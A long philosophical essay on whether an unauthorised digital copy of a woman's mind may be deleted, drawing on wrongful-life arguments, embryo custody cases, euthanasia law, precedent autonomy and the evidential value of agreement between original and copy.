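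McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* discusses lives that are not worth living because of conditions that someone could improve. As long as the copy's life is of that kind, mercy requires improving it rather than deleting it. People who can't improve her life have a stronger claim that deleting her is merciful. Emma's makers prepare special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes. A technician at a military site who couldn't free one of these Emmas might delete her at her own request to spare her years of torment, and could truthfully say that it was the kindest thing they could do. This might even be true of the makers if they had damaged her beyond repair. They would then be right to end her suffering, but would have to answer for both the damage and the death it made necessary.

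Emma might never ask to be deleted, however bad her life was, because her makers give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes requiring that sentient digital minds have some ability to say they want to leave their circumstances. But that ability can also be abused. Bradley and Saad discuss Schwitzgebel and Garza's hypothetical Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument designed to long for a fatal plunge into the sun. A company could likewise build a longing for deletion into its obsolete workers, then present deleting them as granting their wish.

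### If leaving is easy

A bolder defense is that starting the copy could not have harmed it, because a copy that dislikes existing can ask to stop. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument about people in *Free Disposal*, a 2007 Econlib post. He thought it was easy to tell whether children gain from being born, even though nobody can observe people who never existed. He reasoned that people could stop existing but almost none choose to, so almost everyone must prefer to exist. In economists' language, life is a good with free or nearly free disposal. He quoted Epicurus, who asked of anyone who claimed it was better not to be born, "why does he not pass away out of life?"

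Caplan returned to the subject on Econlib in 2010, comparing life to a gift of $100, which the recipient can always throw away. He conceded that suicide causes other people great pain, whereas nobody misses a person who never existed. But he replied that an unwanted $100 can be a nuisance too, and that it would be far-fetched to doubt that either gift is usually a benefit.

The comparison is flawed because someone who throws away $100 is back where they started. Another economist, Greg Mankiw, had already objected on Econlib in 2007 that never being born is not obviously equivalent to being born and then ending one's life. Choosing to stay alive is also weaker evidence than Caplan thought. One reader of the 2010 post noted that a person trapped in a pit of poisonous snakes may struggle to survive for quite a while, even though the pit is not a good place to be.

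In a 1999 paper on wrongful life, Shiffrin objects to imposing existence on someone even when that existence is good. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the comfortable people of a neighboring island but can't visit or contact them. He drops cubes of gold from a plane, each worth $5 million, and one breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, but he never agreed to the risk, and Shiffrin thinks the rich man owes him an apology and compensation. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save her life, because that spares her something worse, but creating someone doesn't spare them anything, since nobody is in danger before they exist. Shiffrin adds that a person can't easily escape an unwanted existence, because suicide is often physically, emotionally and morally agonizing.

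Deletion could remove the physical part of that burden. But the scan copied Ines's fear of death and any religious objection she has to suicide. The copy would have to leave any friends it has, and it would lose whatever good its future held, a loss it could not have suffered before it existed. Having the option of deletion also creates the burden that Velleman described in the case of the dinner invitation. Once everyone knows that the copy can leave whenever it likes, the people paying for its hardware may start to wonder why it hasn't, and the copy may feel that it has to justify staying.

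If only the company can delete the copy, the copy must ask to be deleted and perhaps convince the company, which is nothing like free disposal. Caplan's argument would be stronger if the company had given the copy a reliable way to end its own existence from the first minute. If such a copy knew its situation, had not been edited, and chose to go on for ten years, that would be fairly good evidence that it found its life worth continuing. But it would not show that the company had been entitled to create the copy, just as the injured man's keeping the gold does not show that he agreed to have it dropped on him.

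### Permission, refusal and repair

The copy's request can make deletion permissible if the copy is competent and informed, nobody has engineered its wish, and it has steadily turned down a decent life elsewhere. The copy can waive its right not to be killed. It doesn't need Ines's agreement, even if it is a continuation of her, because the year it has lived and the years it would lose belong to its own branch.

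Refusing such a request can be a further wrong. The German court allows every doctor to decline to help, but a doctor who declines isn't keeping the patient alive, whereas the company is keeping the copy running. The company decided without asking that this mind should exist, and by refusing it would decide so again, this time against an explicit objection. An employee who can't bear to delete anyone may still decline, as long as the company hands the copy over to someone who will consider the request.

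Deleting the copy at its own request doesn't repair the wrong of making it. Shanti De Corte's doctors gave her relief, and nobody thought this settled anything between her and the bombers. Suppose the copy also tells the company that deleting it would make them even. If the copy says so freely, it may release the company from what it owes the copy. But a creditor who forgives a loan has not been repaid, and the company likewise would not have made up for what it did. The copy also can't forgive what the company did to Ines.

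### Who should decide, and who should delete

The company that made the copy should not judge its request to be deleted. Bradley and Saad note that a surgeon needs much stronger evidence of consent to take a kidney for a stranger than to perform a routine operation that benefits the patient. A deletion that saves the company money and removes a witness should require evidence at least as strong as the kidney donation does. A reasonable panel to judge the request would include a clinician, an engineer who can check whether the copy has been edited, and a judge or someone similarly independent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI organizations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds and that oversight become more independent over time. The representative for a copy that asks to be deleted should not work for the company.

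It is best to move the copy first and then ask whether it still wants to be deleted. A transfer to an independent host ends the company's control, lets the copy check what it has been told, and gives it some experience of the main alternative to deletion. If it still wants to die after giving life there a fair try, the host can delete it without relying on a request that the company's treatment produced. The company should pay for this through a fund it can't cut off. If it could stop the money whenever the copy took too long to decide, the host would come uncomfortably close to working with the company against the copy.

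In an emergency, an outsider may have to act without a panel. Suppose someone is torturing the copy, and a sympathetic technician can delete it but can't move it, pause it or stop the torture. Millum's tattoo case suggests that the technician may delete the copy if it asks. The company can't treat itself as an outsider if it created the emergency.

### What the company still owes

Once the copy is gone, the company can't make up for wronging it by treating the next one well because, as Bradley and Saad observe, benefits in one life don't compensate for wrongs in another. Similarly, a thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a stranger a generous present.

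Some obligations to the copy can outlast it. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case that carrying out dead people's wishes can benefit the dead. If the copy asked the company to destroy the hospital file, deliver a letter to its sister and never start another instance, its death is no reason to ignore those requests. Someone who doubts that anything can benefit the dead can still think that promises to them bind the living.

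Any money the company owed the copy for its year of isolation should go to the copy's estate, meaning the people or causes it named. Under English law, most personal injury claims once ended when the victim died, so a careless driver could owe less for killing someone than for disabling them. Parliament largely abolished that rule in 1934. If the rule applied to copies, a company could reduce what it owed by treating a copy so badly that it asked to be deleted.

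The copy's request does not affect Ines's claims. She can still demand the destruction of the file, compensation, an apology, and a full account of what the company learned from her mind. The company should tell the copy's friends how the copy came to want to die. If the copy was a new person, its claims now depend on its estate and on anyone else willing to press them. If it was a continuation of Ines, the person the company isolated for a year is, in the sense that matters, still alive, and she could claim for that year herself, although she remembers none of it.

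## When the original demands deletion

Destroying the file and collecting compensation may not satisfy Ines. She may want the copy deleted too, even if it is content with its life. She could argue that her mind is hers to control, that the copy knows things she has never told anyone, that she never agreed to have a second self, and that the company built the copy from data that belongs to her.

The strength of these reasons depends on what deletion would destroy. The company may have only the hospital file and never have started an instance from it. It may instead be running a copy that wants to live, or one whose wishes nobody knows.

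### A file that has never run

While the company has only the file, no copy exists yet that could object to deletion. The closest human parallel is frozen embryos. Courts have had to decide what should happen to them when one of the two people they came from doesn't want a child.

In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), the Tennessee Supreme Court decided a divorced couple's dispute over seven frozen embryos, each of four to eight cells. Mary Sue Davis wanted to donate them to another couple. Junior Davis had grown up in a home for boys after his parents divorced, and he was vehemently against fathering a child who wouldn't live with both parents. The court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property but deserved special respect because they might become people. It concluded that donation would burden Junior more than the lack of it would burden Mary Sue. He would spend the rest of his life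 either wondering whether he had a child or knowing that he had one and having no say in its upbringing. She would know that her fertility treatment had been futile. The court said that the person who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win if the other has another reasonable way to become a parent, but that this was not an automatic veto.

Natallie Evans and Howard Johnston created embryos in 2001, before surgeons removed her ovaries, and she had no other way to have a genetic child. JURIST's *Europe rights court rules UK woman cannot implant embryos without consent* (2007) reports that Johnston withdrew his consent after they broke up. British law let either of them do so at any time before implantation, and in April 2007 the European Court of Human Rights held that this didn't violate Evans's rights. University of Exeter's *Dignity & Democracy* (2026) defends the result because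 the power to withdraw consent protects each person's dignity, even when the other person's loss is tremendous. According to New Law Journal's *Human rights—Embryo—Frozen stored embryos* (2007), the judges gave states wide discretion in regulating the decision to become a genetic parent. In a similar dispute in 1996, Israel's Supreme Court let Ruti Nahmani use embryos over her estranged husband's objection.

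Ines has a stronger claim to have the file deleted than Johnston had to have the embryos destroyed. He agreed to the treatment and later changed his mind, whereas she never agreed to anything. The company stands to lose a product, which is a smaller loss than the one Evans faced, her last chance of a genetic child. The file also has no second source whose wishes a court would have to weigh against Ines's. Her authority should include the choice to keep the file. The Tennessee court mentions an earlier case in which an IVF patient received $50,000 for emotional distress because a doctor had deliberately destroyed the contents of her petri dish.

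On the figures the Tennessee court cites, an embryo like the Davises' had roughly a 7 to 16 percent chance of becoming a baby, while the file would become a conscious adult as soon as somebody ran it. If potential earns respect, the file should earn more than the embryo. But the plans and attachments stored in the file are Ines's, and she is at home acting on them, so destroying it disappoints nobody who has ever existed, unless she wanted it kept. A file saved after the copy had run for a year would be different, because it would hold the only record of a year that somebody lived.

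If the copy would be a continuation of Ines, her authority over the file is even greater. Running it would give her a second life she hasn't asked for, and she may refuse it, just as a patient may refuse resuscitation.

### When the copy wants to live

In her 1971 essay "A Defense of Abortion," the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asks you to imagine waking up to find that someone has connected your body to an unconscious violinist with a kidney ailment. Only you have the right blood type, and he needs to stay connected for nine months. Thomson thinks you may unplug yourself even though he will die, but that if he miraculously survives, you may not slit his throat. *Is There a Right to the Death of the Foetus?* (Mathison and Davis, 2017) quotes her as writing that "you have no right to be guaranteed his death."

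Ines isn't connected to the copy. It uses none of her blood, and the company pays for the electricity. She can still distance herself from it by keeping it out of her bank account and her home and refusing to have anything to do with it. If the company had been running the copy on a computer it stole from her, she could demand the computer back, though she might have to wait briefly while someone moved the copy to another one. McMahan argues similarly that a pregnant woman who could have the fetus removed alive should accept some extra burden to avoid killing it.

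With an artificial womb, a fetus could survive the end of a pregnancy without Thomson's miracle, because doctors could transfer it to a machine where it would go on developing. Philosophers have therefore asked whether the genetic parents could still insist on its death. In *Ectogenesis, Abortion and a Right to the Death of the Fetus*, Räsänen (2017) argues that they could if both agreed. His reasons are that nobody should have to become a genetic parent against their will, that people are entitled to keep their genes private, and that they may destroy what they own. Mathison and Davis reject all three arguments, although they strongly support a right to abortion.

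One of Räsänen's examples closely resembles Ines's case. A mad scientist steals his DNA, clones him and grows the clone in an artificial womb. Räsänen concludes that he has a right to the death of that fetus. Hendricks (2018), in *There is no right to the death of the fetus*, replies that the scientist did wrong by taking the DNA, and that making a clone from it didn't make matters worse. The second claim is hard to accept in Ines's case. If the company had locked the scan in a drawer, nobody could have questioned the copy about her life, so starting the copy was a further wrong.

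Even so, Räsänen's conclusion doesn't follow. Blackshaw and Rodger (2019), in *Ectogenesis and the case against the right to the death of the foetus*, point out that having your rights violated, for instance by theft, doesn't normally give you a right to kill the violator. Ines has even less of a case, because the copy isn't the one who wronged her. Mathison and Davis imagine a surgeon who takes a kidney from an anesthetized woman because another patient needs it. She could sue the surgeon for everything he owns, but if the other patient knew nothing about the theft and would now die without the kidney, she couldn't have it removed from him.

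#### Privacy and ownership

Ines's privacy argument is much stronger than a genetic parent's. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, and Blackshaw and Rodger note that a scientist could recover very little of either parent's genetic code from the child alone. Stratman (2020) says in *Ectogestation and the Problem of Abortion* that the privacy argument could work only for a clone. The copy reveals far more than a clone would, because it remembers things no genome contains, such as what Ines said to her mother in their last quarrel. But Mathison and Davis also argue that genetic privacy protects people against the misuse of their information, such as an insurer refusing to cover them, and not against the information being out in the world. That distinction applies to memories too. What the copy knows could hurt Ines if it told people or if the company forced it to, but a court can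 forbid both.

Ownership is a weaker ground. Räsänen says that children aren't property because they are persons, and he admits that his conclusion might change if an early fetus were a person too. He didn't mean his argument to cover a conscious adult. Even if a copy matters less than a human being, Stratman's example of a dog may still apply. Smith adopts a healthy dog, tires of it and decides to have it put down, although Jones has offered it a good home. Stratman thinks Smith may have a legal right to kill the dog but no moral right. If an independent host is willing to take the copy, Ines's claim to delete it is no stronger than Smith's claim to kill the dog.

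*Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 JURIST commentary by the law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, discusses the television series *Upload*, set in a society that treats uploaded people as property. Living customers pay for their dead relatives' digital afterlives and can freeze, alter or delete the uploaded relatives. Marinotti and Lubin call this a virtual form of servitude. Ines would probably be a kinder owner than the company, but the copy's life would still depend on her goodwill.

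#### Control and the second self

Courts in the short story "Lena" rule that a man has no right to control how others use his brain scan. Ines should have that right over the file, and over anything that affects her own thoughts. But the copy also has thoughts, so if people are entitled to control their own minds, the copy is too.

Ines might answer that the copy is a continuation of her, so she is deciding about her own life. But the copy could say the same about Ines. If being a continuation of the same person gave her the authority to have the copy deleted, it would also give the copy the authority to have her killed. It is more sensible to conclude that each has authority only over its own life.

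Ines may also object to the copy's mere existence. Stratman imagines someone who learns late in life that they have an identical twin. It would be peculiar to think they had a right against the twin's existence. The parallel isn't perfect, because no one made the twin by stealing from its sibling, and twins don't have each other's memories. Those differences strengthen Ines's complaint against the company, but the copy still has just as much of a life to lose. She may also worry that she has become replaceable. Kamm (2012), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, considers the same worry about clones, and suggests that people presumably have value as persons because they are self-conscious and can respond to reasons. Ines has those capacities no matter how many other people have them.

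A copy could also burden the original as an unwanted child can burden a parent. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen uses the term "attributional parenthood" for the attitude that genetic parents still owe something to a child even when the law no longer holds them responsible. Ines's friends might ask why she never calls the copy, or expect her to explain something it said in public. She might come to feel responsible for it herself. In Leslie Cannold's 1995 study of 45 Australian women, several said they would still feel an obligation after transferring a fetus to an artificial womb.

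Hendricks objects that nobody has shown that such harms are great enough to justify a death. Blackshaw and Rodger add that a death might leave the same feelings behind. Ines could well be haunted by the deletion of someone who remembered her childhood. Kaczor (2018) also criticizes Räsänen's argument in *Ectogenesis and a right to the death of the prenatal human being*. In a passage that Stratman quotes, he observes that once there is a fetus, its genetic parents can no longer avoid becoming parents. Deletion also comes too late for Ines, because it would end the copy's life but a company would still have copied her.

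Mathison and Davis make a stronger claim about children who have already been born. They think a parent's wish not to be a parent is no reason at all to kill a child, not even a small one that the child's interests easily outweigh. The same seems true of the copy. Ines's distress is a good reason for the company to spend a great deal of money on her and for a court to restrict what the copy may do, but it is no reason to kill the copy.

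#### What changes once someone is running

The embryo cases gave great weight to the unwilling parent because the embryos had little status of their own. The trial judge in *Davis v. Davis* had treated them as persons, which would have meant deciding each dispute by what was best for the child. The Tennessee Supreme Court rejected this because it didn't think eight cells were a person. A running copy is a conscious being with interests, so the trial judge's approach suits it much better. The court also mentions a Louisiana statute that forbids intentionally destroying IVF embryos and requires that unwanted ones be available for adoption. That is close to what the copy needs, though many people would find it excessive for embryos.

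Self-defense is the obvious exception. Blackshaw and Rodger say that killing in self-defense must be necessary and must prevent more harm than it causes. If the copy were emptying Ines's savings account or planning to take her place, she would be entitled to protection. But whoever runs the copy's computer could almost always protect her by cutting its connection to the outside world, without ending the copy's life.

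### When nobody knows what the copy wants

The company may be running the copy without giving it any way to communicate, perhaps because the company only wants to record the simulated brain's activity. Or police may find the copy on a stolen server, with no way yet to talk to it. In either case, Ines demands deletion, and the copy can't tell anyone whether it objects.

In most such cases, somebody should connect the copy and ask it what it wants. Ines can wait another week for an engineer to do this. But if the copy runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, it would live through about nineteen years in that week, possibly in total isolation, so the engineer should slow it down first.

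Some copies may be unreachable for longer. Ines could then offer to speak for hers, since she knows better than anyone what she would want in its place. On the first evening, she would be an unusually good judge of its wishes, because she and the copy were the same person that morning. Relatives who have to guess a patient's wishes don't have that advantage, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they correctly predicted which treatments patients would want only about 68% of the time. But Ines wants the copy gone, and she is imagining its situation without having lived in it. People who become paralyzed often come to value lives that they once thought they wouldn't want. After ten years, the copy's friends would know more about its wishes than she would.

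Deleting a copy that wants to live is also a worse mistake than unknowingly keeping one that wants to die. The second copy has to endure an unwanted existence, but someone can still end it later, whereas nobody can reverse a deletion. Emergency doctors treat unconscious strangers for the same reason. The main exception would be clear evidence that the copy is suffering terribly, because waiting would then be cruel. Even then, the engineers should first try to relieve the suffering or pause the copy with its state intact.

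### An instruction the copy remembers giving

Perhaps Ines anticipated this and, five years before the operation, signed a document that said "delete any copy of me." The copy remembers signing the document and meaning it, but has changed its mind now that it is the one to be deleted.

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about similar instructions from people who later develop dementia. They call the authority of a person's earlier decisions over their later treatment "precedent autonomy". Its best-known defender, Ronald Dworkin, discusses a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited Margo reported that she read mysteries by skipping around at random, painted much the same picture again and again, and was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, while competent, she had signed a document refusing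 treatment for any other life-threatening illness, or even asking to be killed.

Dworkin bases his answer on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, and Margo still has many. Critical interests are interests in living the kind of life one believes to be good, even when doing so isn't enjoyable. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks that respecting her autonomy means following the view she held when she could. He allows that there might be other reasons not to act on the document.

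The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in a 1995 article, "Dworkin on Dementia." She argued that people sign such documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that many don't care about the overall story of their lives as much as Dworkin supposes. They also lose the chance to reconsider as they learn more. If dementia changes someone enough, she added, it is doubtful that the person who signed had any special authority over the current patient. She thought doctors should give priority to the current patient.

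A Dutch doctor faced this problem in April 2016. Her patient was a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's who had written, some years earlier, that she wanted euthanasia when she had to go into a nursing home and thought the time was right. Once there, she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman moved while the doctor was injecting the lethal drugs, and her family held her until it was over. A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, and prosecutors charged her with murder. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019.

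In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request for euthanasia from a patient whose dementia has left them unable to form or express a wish. The other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor doesn't have to confirm the request with a patient who can no longer understand the question, but must consider whether the patient's behavior shows that the request no longer fits the situation.

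None of this gives Ines's instruction any authority over a competent copy. Dworkin let the earlier Margo decide only because the later one couldn't. If Margo had kept her faculties, she could have revoked the document. The copy can reason as well as Ines could when she signed her instruction. If the copy is a new person, someone else's instruction can't bind it, and if it is a continuation of Ines, it can withdraw the instruction as its own.

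Ines may also have anticipated this and said that any copy would beg for its life and that nobody should listen. Odysseus gave his crew a similar order before sailing past the Sirens, and some people with bipolar disorder arrange for doctors to treat them over their objections during an episode. These arrangements make sense because the later objection comes from a temporary disturbance, and the person recovers and benefits from having been overruled. The copy's wish to live doesn't come from any disturbance, and the copy can't benefit from being deleted because it will no longer exist.

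The instruction should still settle what happens to the file, even if Ines dies on the operating table and can't repeat it. The Tennessee court took this approach to embryos, saying it would enforce a couple's earlier agreement even though couples can't really foresee how they will feel as treatment goes on. The couple could change their agreement only together, while Ines can change her instruction by herself.

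The dementia cases become relevant if the scan was so poor that the copy can't understand its own situation. If such a copy were also suffering without hope of repair, the instruction would be a good reason to delete it. If it were as cheerful as Margo, even Dworkin's argument wouldn't apply unless the copy was a continuation of Ines. Dresser's doubts are hard to dismiss here, because the woman who signed is still alive and may be a different person from the copy.

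When nobody can find out what a copy wants, the original's instruction to delete it is weak evidence of its wishes. Ines probably signed her instruction thinking of herself as the person it would protect, and may have given little thought to waking up as the copy it would delete.

### What Ines can have instead

Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Police who find a kidnapped person set them free. Bostrom and Shulman also think society may need something like child protective services for digital minds, since someone could imprison or abuse them inside a private computer without anyone noticing. Such a service could take the copy from the company the day it learned that the copy existed, and if the copy is a continuation of Ines, the service would be rescuing her.

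Rescue ends the company's control over the copy, but Ines still has to live with the copy's existence. The law has some experience with estranged people who know each other's secrets. In the 1960s the Duchess of Argyll persuaded an English court to stop her former husband from publishing confidences from their marriage. A similar order could forbid the copy to reveal anything private it knows about Ines from before the scan, and forbid anyone to question it about her. The order should also bind Ines, because she knows the same private things about the copy. It would need exceptions for doctors, therapists and lawyers. It would also have to let the copy talk about its own childhood in general terms, because making friends would be very hard otherwise.

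Erasing the copy's memories of Ines's life would remove forty-one years of its past and might leave no recognizable person. If Ines is worried about fraud, she can change her passwords, and her bank can stop accepting security answers that the copy also knows.

The copy should have a separate legal identity, with a new name and its own money. It would have no claim to Ines's house or marriage, and she wouldn't be liable for its debts. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. By that principle, the theft behind the copy's creation doesn't lower its moral status. They accept that there could be practical reasons to treat some copies differently, for example by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

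A separate identity is harder to justify if the copy is a continuation of Ines, because it then has some claim to the home and savings it remembers earning. The company can ease any dispute over them by paying for the copy to start again, so that Ines doesn't have to share what she has.

Ines could also ask a court to forbid the copy from contacting her. That would be a small hardship if the copy had relationships of its own, but a greater one on its first evening, when everyone it loves is also someone she loves. She shouldn't be able to extend the order to her sister. A divorced man can refuse to see his former wife, but he can't stop his parents from inviting her to lunch. The sister may find the copy unbearable or be glad to have it around, and she should decide for herself whether to see it.

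Ines may keep to the no-contact order, never hear a word about her secrets, and still lie awake because the copy exists. The company should pay her for that distress, on top of whatever it owes her for the scan and the use of her memories. It should keep paying for as long as the copy lives, because it made a copy that she can't reasonably ask anyone to delete.

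## When the original and the copy both ask for deletion

Ines and her copy may both object to what the company did without both wanting the copy deleted, though many people who read about their objections in a newspaper will assume that they do. Ines may want the copy deleted while the copy wants a new host and a lawyer. Or the copy may want to die while Ines, who is just as angry with the company, hopes it will live. Whoever decides has to ask each of them what should happen now.

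When both want deletion, the case looks about as easy as it could be. The two people with the most at stake agree, and only the company that wronged them might object. That leaves the question of what Ines's agreement adds to the copy's own request.

### What Ines can and can't agree to

If Ines also asks for deletion, her request doesn't change much. It rules out objections on her behalf, such as that she might have wanted the copy to testify to everything the company asked about her. But those objections were never strong enough to block a valid request from the copy.

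Her agreement is more useful for the hospital file, which is hers to keep or destroy. If she has it destroyed and no other saved states exist, a copy that dreads another instance waking up in its place gets the assurance it wanted.

Ines's demand can't make up for a flaw in the copy's consent. If the company lied to the copy about where else it could live, the copy's request fails one of the tests for validity, even if Ines's demand is free, informed and steady. A panel shouldn't use her demand to make up the difference even when the copy's request only just falls short, because the copy would be waiving its own right not to be killed, and Ines has no share in that right.

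### How much their agreement proves

The panel could instead treat Ines's opinion as evidence. The panel may doubt the copy's judgment that deletion would be better for it than life with an independent host. Ines's agreement seems to support that judgment strongly, because she has the same character as the copy and forty-one years of the same memories.

How strong their agreement is as evidence depends on whether Ines and the copy reached their opinions independently. Suppose the panel starts from even odds, and each of them is right about such questions 80 percent of the time. If they are independent, both will be right in 64 of 100 cases and both wrong in 4, so when they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time. Multiplying odds gives the same result, since each opinion alone is worth 4 to 1 and the two together are worth 16 to 1. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic,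 Gaba and colleagues (2025) treat a rule of this kind as a special case of their method, which holds when the sources are independent and the starting odds are even.

Now suppose that 70 percent of the time the copy automatically reaches Ines's answer because it has her mind, and the rest of the time it judges independently. In 1,000 cases, Ines is right in 800. The copy repeats her answer in 560 of those and gets another 192 right independently, so both are right in 752. Ines is wrong in the other 200. The copy repeats her mistake in 140 of those and makes the same mistake independently in 12, so both are wrong in 152. They agree in 904 cases and are right in 752 of them, or about 83 percent.

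| How often the copy repeats Ines's judgment | Chance they are right if they agree | Chance the copy is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 83% | 50% |
| Always | 80% | They never disagree |

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett compares two students who are each right five times in six. When they agree, they are about 96 percent likely to be right if they work independently, but only 83 percent if one always copies the other. Barnett argues that agreement can add nothing even when nobody copies. Suppose millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that they never misapply. Hearing that they all think the chicken is male gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one of them. According to Barnett, how much agreement adds depends on how confidently an outsider could have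 predicted it. If Ines has told her friends for years that she could never live as a copy, the panel could have predicted what a one-day-old copy would say, so on Barnett's account the copy's agreement would add little.

Questioning Ines and the copy in separate rooms doesn't make their answers independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think the same way. Ines and the copy have the same habits of thought. Both may also have believed the company when it told them no other host would take the copy.

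The last column of the table suggests a better reason to consult both the original and the copy, which is that the panel learns more from a second opinion if it differs from the first. With 70 percent repetition, agreement raises the panel's confidence from 80 percent to only 83, but disagreement lowers it to 50. If the copy is the one who wants to live, the copy's refusal settles the matter regardless of the panel's confidence.

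The 70 percent figure is invented but plausible. It implies that Ines and the copy would give opposite answers about 10 percent of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six imaginary emergencies and asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again about a week later with the characters' names changed, and in 14 percent of cases people switched to the opposite side. If Ines and a week-old copy disagreed that often, then under the same model the copy would repeat her answer about 56 percent of the time, and their agreement would justify 85 percent confidence in their answer. However, the copy is answering a different sort of question, about its own death, and its week has been much stranger than any participant's.

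### What divergence adds

Time apart should make the original's and the copy's opinions more independent. In an experiment by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, people answered eight questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and then guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses was better than the first guess alone, and the improvement was larger if they waited three weeks between guesses. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that averaging reduced the squared error in that experiment by about 8 percent when the second guess came immediately and about 18 percent after the delay. The paper also describes a repeat of the experiment, in which averaging helped in both conditions.

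Waiting may not always help much, however. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of people matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, combining one person's repeated decisions also improved accuracy, but a delay between them did not make the gain significantly larger. A year gives Ines and the copy different experiences as well as a delay. The copy has met people Ines has never heard of and knows what its life is like, which she can only imagine.

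But as Ines becomes more independent of the copy, she also knows less about it. Suppose that after ten years her opinion is completely independent, but she is right about the copy's interests only 55 percent of the time. If the copy is still right 80 percent of the time, they are right 83 percent of the time when they agree, the same as when the copy repeated her 70 percent of the time. So her support may never add much, because on the first evening she knows the copy very well but says what it would have said anyway, and by the time her opinion is independent she knows too little about the copy.

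Their agreement could count for more if they tended to make different mistakes. *The problem of dependency* argues that the truth is more complicated than the standard view, which holds that evidence from connected sources is redundant and makes people overconfident. One reason, according to Barnett, is that two people with complementary skills may rarely be wrong about the same thing, and then their agreement counts for even more than that of independent judges. Ines can check what the company says about the outside world, while the copy knows whether its days are bearable. So giving Ines the company's records and letting her look for errors would help more than asking her whether she agrees.

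A panel that wants more confidence should mostly ask other people. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. After a little practice, people gave nearly the same estimate each time, so averaging their own answers no longer helped. Averaging across different people still did. Ines may have equally settled views about what makes a life worth living, and the copy will have inherited them. A friend the copy has made since the scan, or a psychiatrist who has never met Ines, is more likely to notice something they have both missed.

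### Pressure on the copy

The copy could ask for deletion before Ines says anything, because it can infer how she feels from how it would feel in her place. It may see itself as an intruder in her family who is using her name and could do her job. It loves the people she loves, and it may decide that all of them would be happier without it.

If Ines pressures the copy, she is unusually well placed to succeed, because she knows what it is ashamed of and which appeals it has never been able to resist. Under California's Health and Safety Code section 443.17, it is a felony to knowingly coerce or unduly influence someone into requesting a drug to end their life. If a similar law covered copies, Ines might break it by falsely telling the copy that its sister couldn't bear to think about it, but probably not by crying in front of the copy, even though crying might be more effective.

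Ines may also put pressure on the panel. Dutch doctors say patients and their relatives are pressing them harder over euthanasia, according to NL Times' *Societal change behind increase in euthanasia; Doctors experience more pressure* (2026). Ines has been wronged, and panel members who can't undo that may badly want to give her something.

A case reviewed by the Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees in 2014 shows how hard it can be to separate two linked requests. A woman in her eighties had depended on her husband's care since a stroke more than 25 years earlier. He was seriously ill, refused to have his lower leg amputated, and asked to die. She asked too, because she couldn't imagine life without him. One independent doctor saw them together in a hospital room, where the husband did the talking. A psychiatrist had interviewed the woman alone and concluded that her wish was her own,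 so the committee accepted that her request was voluntary. But it said the doctor should have spoken to each partner separately, particularly because she depended on her husband. It added that a doctor who assesses both partners is in a difficult position if one meets the legal criteria and the other doesn't. The committees now expect a different independent doctor to assess each partner.

Ines and the copy need separate assessors even more than that couple did, because deletion would rid Ines of someone she never wanted to exist. The husband was about to die himself and had nothing to gain from his wife's death.

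The panel should also interview the copy before the copy learns what Ines wants. Once it knows that she has demanded its deletion, asking to live means refusing her, and nobody can make it forget that she asked. This order also helps the panel judge how much the agreement between Ines and the copy is worth, because the copy can't be going along with a demand it hasn't heard.

The panel can't hide Ines's demand forever, because the copy may reasonably want to know about it before making an irreversible choice. The panel should tell the copy after the first interview, then ask again whether it wants to be deleted. If the copy was planning on Monday to move to a new host, but asks for deletion on Tuesday, an hour after hearing about Ines's demand, the panel should wait while someone finds out what changed.

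Some copies will say openly that they want to die for Ines's sake. That doesn't automatically invalidate the request. Dutch rules don't treat a patient's request as involuntary merely because the patient feels like a burden, and competent people may make sacrifices for others. But the panel should first try to remove the reason for the sacrifice, for instance by giving the copy a new name and a life in which it and Ines never have to meet. It should also ask whether Ines would feel better afterwards, because the sacrifice would fail if she spent years wondering whether she had driven the copy to its death.

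### When Ines wants the copy to live

The copy may ask for deletion while Ines begs it to stay. After a few years she may think of it as a sister, and it is the only other person who remembers her childhood from the inside. She may believe that deletion is killing and not want to take part in it. She may also be suing the company and need the copy as a witness.

None of this gives Ines a veto over the copy's deletion. A woman may plead with her dying brother to hold on until Christmas, and he should probably listen, but the decision is his. A court could reasonably ask the copy to wait a few days so it can record its testimony, but forcing it to live ten more years in case there is an appeal would be much harder to justify. Ines has a complaint against the company because she didn't choose to be copied, but the copy didn't choose this either, and it has no duty to stay alive for her sake.

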